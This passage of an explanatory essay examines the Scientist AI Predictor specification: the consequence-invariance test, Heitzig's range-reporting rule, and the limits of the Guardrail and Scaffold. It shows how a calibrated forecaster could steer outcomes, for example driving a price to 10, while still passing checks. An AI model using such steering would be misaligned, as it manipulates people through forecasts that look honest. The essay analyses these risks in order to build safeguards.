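Even without an explicit reward, training could favour certain outcomes in some less obvious way. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose a mathematical test they call consequence-invariance. The test relabels the possible futures, leaving the past unchanged and swapping each future with one that has the same prior probability. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, under every such relabelling, it gives the relabelled question the same probability as the original. The posterior passes this test. A partly trained Predictor almost certainly fails it because of ordinary errors, so the specification applies the requirement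 to the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

The main example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, such as a share price measured from today's level, so that it starts at zero. The chance of a rise equals the published forecast, except that it never goes below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a forecaster can steer the price and still be perfectly calibrated when the forecasts are checked against the results. To bring the price to 10, the forecaster announces 3/4 whenever it is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The price rises by half a point per step on average, reaches 10 after about 20 steps, and then spends about 93% of its time within two points of 10.

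The relevant relabelling swaps rises and falls everywhere, in both the random noise and the forecasts. An invariant Predictor that announces 3/4 when the price is at 5 must announce 1/4 when the price is at −5 and 1/2 when it is at zero. The table applies this test to three ways of steering.

| Price relative to today | Forecast of a rise when steering to 10 | When holding the price at today's level | When driving it to 10 or −10 |
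|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| −5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 15 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Passes the mirror test? | no | yes | yes |

Steering to 10 fails because it requires the same push at 5 and at −5. Bengio and colleagues point out that steering towards zero passes, since the mirror leaves zero unchanged. In the share price version, a Predictor could hold the price near today's level indefinitely. If it always announced 1/2 instead, the price would typically be about 10 points away after 100 steps. The last column extends their example. A Predictor that steered towards a large move in either direction would also pass, and half the time it would bring the price to 10.

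Both of the permitted strategies would also get better Brier scores than an honest forecast of 1/2, if they were scored. If the forecast is 3/4 and the event then happens with probability 3/4, the expected penalty is about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 1/2. So the mirror test is no substitute for keeping the outcomes of published forecasts out of training.

More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the number moves around a circle, like the hand of a clock, and a random draw shifts its starting point after the Predictor goes into use. All positions are then interchangeable, so an invariant Predictor must give the same forecast at each and can't steer toward any particular one. But many real questions have little symmetry. Swapping success and failure in the startup example would turn the self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which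 belong to a different reaction function, so the mirror gives no reason to treat 0.1 and 0.9 alike.

The test also depends on the prior. The mirror works in the random walk because the prior gives forecasts of 3/4 and 1/4 equal probability. Bengio and colleagues note that if the prior put all its probability on one set of self-fulfilling forecasts, the posterior would reproduce those forecasts and still count as invariant. This would be true even of the forecasts that steer the price to 10. The design needs a neutral prior, and consequence-invariance can't establish that it has one.

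### A specification without a trained system

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the specification as a new mathematical framework. It comes with no trained Predictor or experiments, and even the step that separates facts from claims is only a list of requirements. Fornasiere and colleagues had said in March that the work was under way and that they would test each component at increasing scales. In September, Lu and Bengio (2026, *AI Safety*) still presented Scientist AI as a set of design requirements.

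Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour. To show a violation, a tester has to find a relabelling that moves the events in question while preserving both the past and the prior. They expect developers can build an objective that satisfies the condition by definition, but they haven't shown that their two-part objective does. They also say the condition may eventually need relaxing.

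Lu and Bengio write that the design removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people. The formal argument does not rule out that training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, but it limits the probability of ending up with one. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found among random ones with about the same training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor a thousand, the limit would be one in a thousand. Nobody can compute either number directly, but Bengio and colleagues argue that the share should be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, or very large ones.

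That argument helps less with self-fulfilling forecasts. A single announcement can start a bank run, and if the announcement is self-consistent, it contains no error to count. The founder's outcome depends on which of three accurate numbers the Scaffold releases, not on coordination among thousands of answers. In these cases, protection comes from the Guardrail and the Scaffold's rule for choosing which forecast to release, so that rule deserves more attention than it gets in the specification.

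### Heitzig's rule for a range

Heitzig proposes a rule for this step that leaves nothing to choose once the system is running. The system reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It isn't enough for the set to contain the chance of success after people read it. A set containing only 0.1 can meet that requirement, and so can one containing only 0.9, which brings back the original choice. The full range from 0 to 1 always meets it, but is useless.

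His stronger requirement starts from the fact that readers may act on part of an answer. An investor who hears "0.1 to 0.4" may settle on 0.3 and behave as if the system had said so. Heitzig requires the reported set to contain exactly the chances that can result when readers act on some part of it:

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a part of C}.

Here f(C′) is the chance of success if the system reports C′. The parts include the empty set, which stands for no answer, so every permitted report contains the baseline. Enlarging a report can add possible reactions but never remove any. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, one of the sets that meet the requirement therefore lies inside all the others, and the system reports that smallest set.

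To apply the rule to the startup, Heitzig has to say how investors react to a set. He assumes that they respond to its midpoint, but that vagueness unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 0.4:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where m is the midpoint and w the width. The system can then build the report in stages, beginning with nothing.

| Stage | New parts that readers could act on | Report so far |
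|---|---|---|
| 1 | no answer | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31; 0.31 and 0.40 together | 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 |
| eventually | | everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, and scattered values up to 0.40 |

The gaps in the final report remain even when the computation becomes finer. An investor would find a report with gaps hard to use, so Heitzig also considers reports that must be unbroken ranges. By the theorem described earlier, such a range runs from the baseline to the end of the re-forecasting path, which is 0.1 to 0.4 for the startup. Heitzig's formula for vague answers doesn't meet the theorem's condition on how people react to ranges, but a direct calculation gives the same range.

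Heitzig's variant, which must include every self-consistent forecast, gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9. He calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. The choice also affects the founder, according to his own formula.

| Report | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

Developers who adopt the narrower range roughly halve the founder's chance of success, while those who adopt the wider one leave it almost unchanged. The system has no discretion, as Heitzig intended, but the people who wrote the rule did when they chose the range. They chose it once, in public and for all questions, so they are less able to favour a particular founder than a system that chooses case by case.

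### What the range gives up

When a forecast has no influence, the rule returns a single number, so an astronomer would lose nothing by using it. For the fictional company 20, the range would run from the undisturbed profit of 6 to the self-consistent forecast of 10.5, if investors react to a range as they would to some figure inside it. Someone comparing the underlying businesses needs the lower end, and a supplier deciding on credit has some use for the upper one. Both need to know which end is the baseline, and they can't work that out from the range alone, because in the startup's range the baseline is the upper end.

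The rule also gives an answer in the school example, where no single forecast is self-consistent. Without a forecast, the pupil gets no help and graduates with probability 0.4. If the forecast is 0.4, the pupil gets help and the probability rises to 0.8. If the forecast is 0.8, the pupil gets no help and the probability returns to 0.4. The smallest set is therefore 0.4 and 0.8. Zezulka and Genin would have reported the same two numbers, but the set lacks their labels, "if not helped" and "if helped", which make the numbers useful.

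The loss is greatest when forecasts are self-defeating. In the epidemic example, where the government imposes distancing with a probability equal to the forecast, the only self-consistent forecast is about 0.53. If the government does nothing without a forecast, the baseline is 0.9. Publishing 0.9 lowers the chance of many cases to 0.27. Heitzig's rule would report the range from 0.27 to 0.9, the smallest that contains both numbers and all the reactions to forecasts between them, even though there is only one self-consistent forecast to choose from. His theorem about baselines and equilibria doesn't apply here because the reaction function slopes downwards, but the rule still does. A developer could reasonably use the single number whenever the Predictor finds only one self-consistent forecast, and keep the range for cases like the startup.

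A wide range can also leave a decision open. An investor who needs at least a 30% chance of success learns little from a range of 0.1 to 0.4. If she acts as if the chance were 0.35, it falls to about 0.26, which is within the range, as guaranteed, but below what she needs. A Predictor with perfect knowledge of the investors would report the same range, so its width doesn't reflect ignorance the way a margin of error does.

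Heitzig sees a use for ranges in the Guardrail, where vagueness is a reason for caution. With a limit of 20%, the Guardrail could release an answer if its predicted risk range is 5–10%, withhold it if the range is 30–40%, and refer it to a person if the range is 10–40%. He acknowledges that his rule doesn't fit the current specification, because the Scaffold releases one number or none.

Scoring rules work badly for ranges, but developers don't have to train the system to produce them. The Predictor estimates a single probability, f(C), for each possible report C, and ordinary scoring works for that. A fixed search procedure then assembles the range. Heitzig adds that no training signal may pass back through the search, for the same reason that Bengio and colleagues stop the signal at the published forecast.

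### Forecasts that nobody released

Both designs need estimates of a startup's chance of success after forecasts that the Scaffold considers but doesn't publish. Each startup receives one report and has one outcome, so the estimates for every other report can't be checked against an outcome. Heitzig lists this problem among his open questions.

Ranges make the problem larger. With probabilities rounded to whole percentage points, there are 101 single forecasts and 5,151 ranges, counting each single forecast as a range of zero width. Under the conditions of Heitzig's theorem, however, the search needs only the reactions to single forecasts along one path. Developers can find out whether investors meet the theorem's condition about ranges only by publishing some ranges.

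Bengio and colleagues require every mechanism in the Predictor's picture of the future to have a counterpart in the past, so it would estimate how investors will react to its forecasts from how people reacted to earlier forecasts. They also suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the records. But volunteers in a game with small stakes may not behave like investors, and investors may trust a famous AI system more than they trusted any analyst. The records for the Predictor's first training run can't include its own forecasts, so it has the least evidence of how people react to them when people first start reading them.

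Uncertainty about reactions can also leave only one consistent forecast when the Scaffold is supposed to choose among several. Suppose the Predictor gives 90% weight to the startup's true reaction function and 10% to a theory that investors ignore forecasts, under which the startup's chance of success stays at 0.4. Its answer for a published forecast of 0.9 is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so 0.9 fails the consistency condition, as does 0.8. The only forecast that passes is about 0.16, which is also what the gradual weighting of the forecast's effect gave at a weight of 0.9. The Scaffold would publish 0.16, and about 13% of such startups would succeed.

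Results from a few dozen startups would discredit the theory that investors ignore forecasts, because it predicts a 40% success rate. The results would not count against a third theory, in which investors follow the true reaction function for low forecasts but treat every forecast above 0.5 as if it were 0.5. Under this theory, the chance of success would never exceed about 0.42, and 0.1 would be the only self-consistent forecast. The theory matches the true reaction function for every forecast the Scaffold has released, so the choice between them has to depend on the prior or on evidence from other forecasters.

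Mistakes that keep a forecast from being published tend to last. If the Predictor wrongly concludes that 0.6 is self-consistent, the Scaffold may publish it, and a success rate of 54% will eventually expose the error. But if the Predictor wrongly concludes that neither 0.8 nor 0.9 is self-consistent, the Scaffold never publishes either one, so no result ever contradicts the mistake. A Scaffold that prefers the lowest chance of failure would then give the founder a forecast of 0.1, when it would have given 0.9 had the Predictor been right.

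Releasing forecasts at random would supply the missing results. The specification allows any explicit, audited criterion, which could include a lottery. Withholding some forecasts at random would measure the baseline, as it does for the counterfactual oracle, without the bias that comes from using only the forecasts the Guardrail blocks. But to provide results for the high forecasts, the Scaffold would have to publish some that the Predictor predicts will be false, and founders and investors would act on them.
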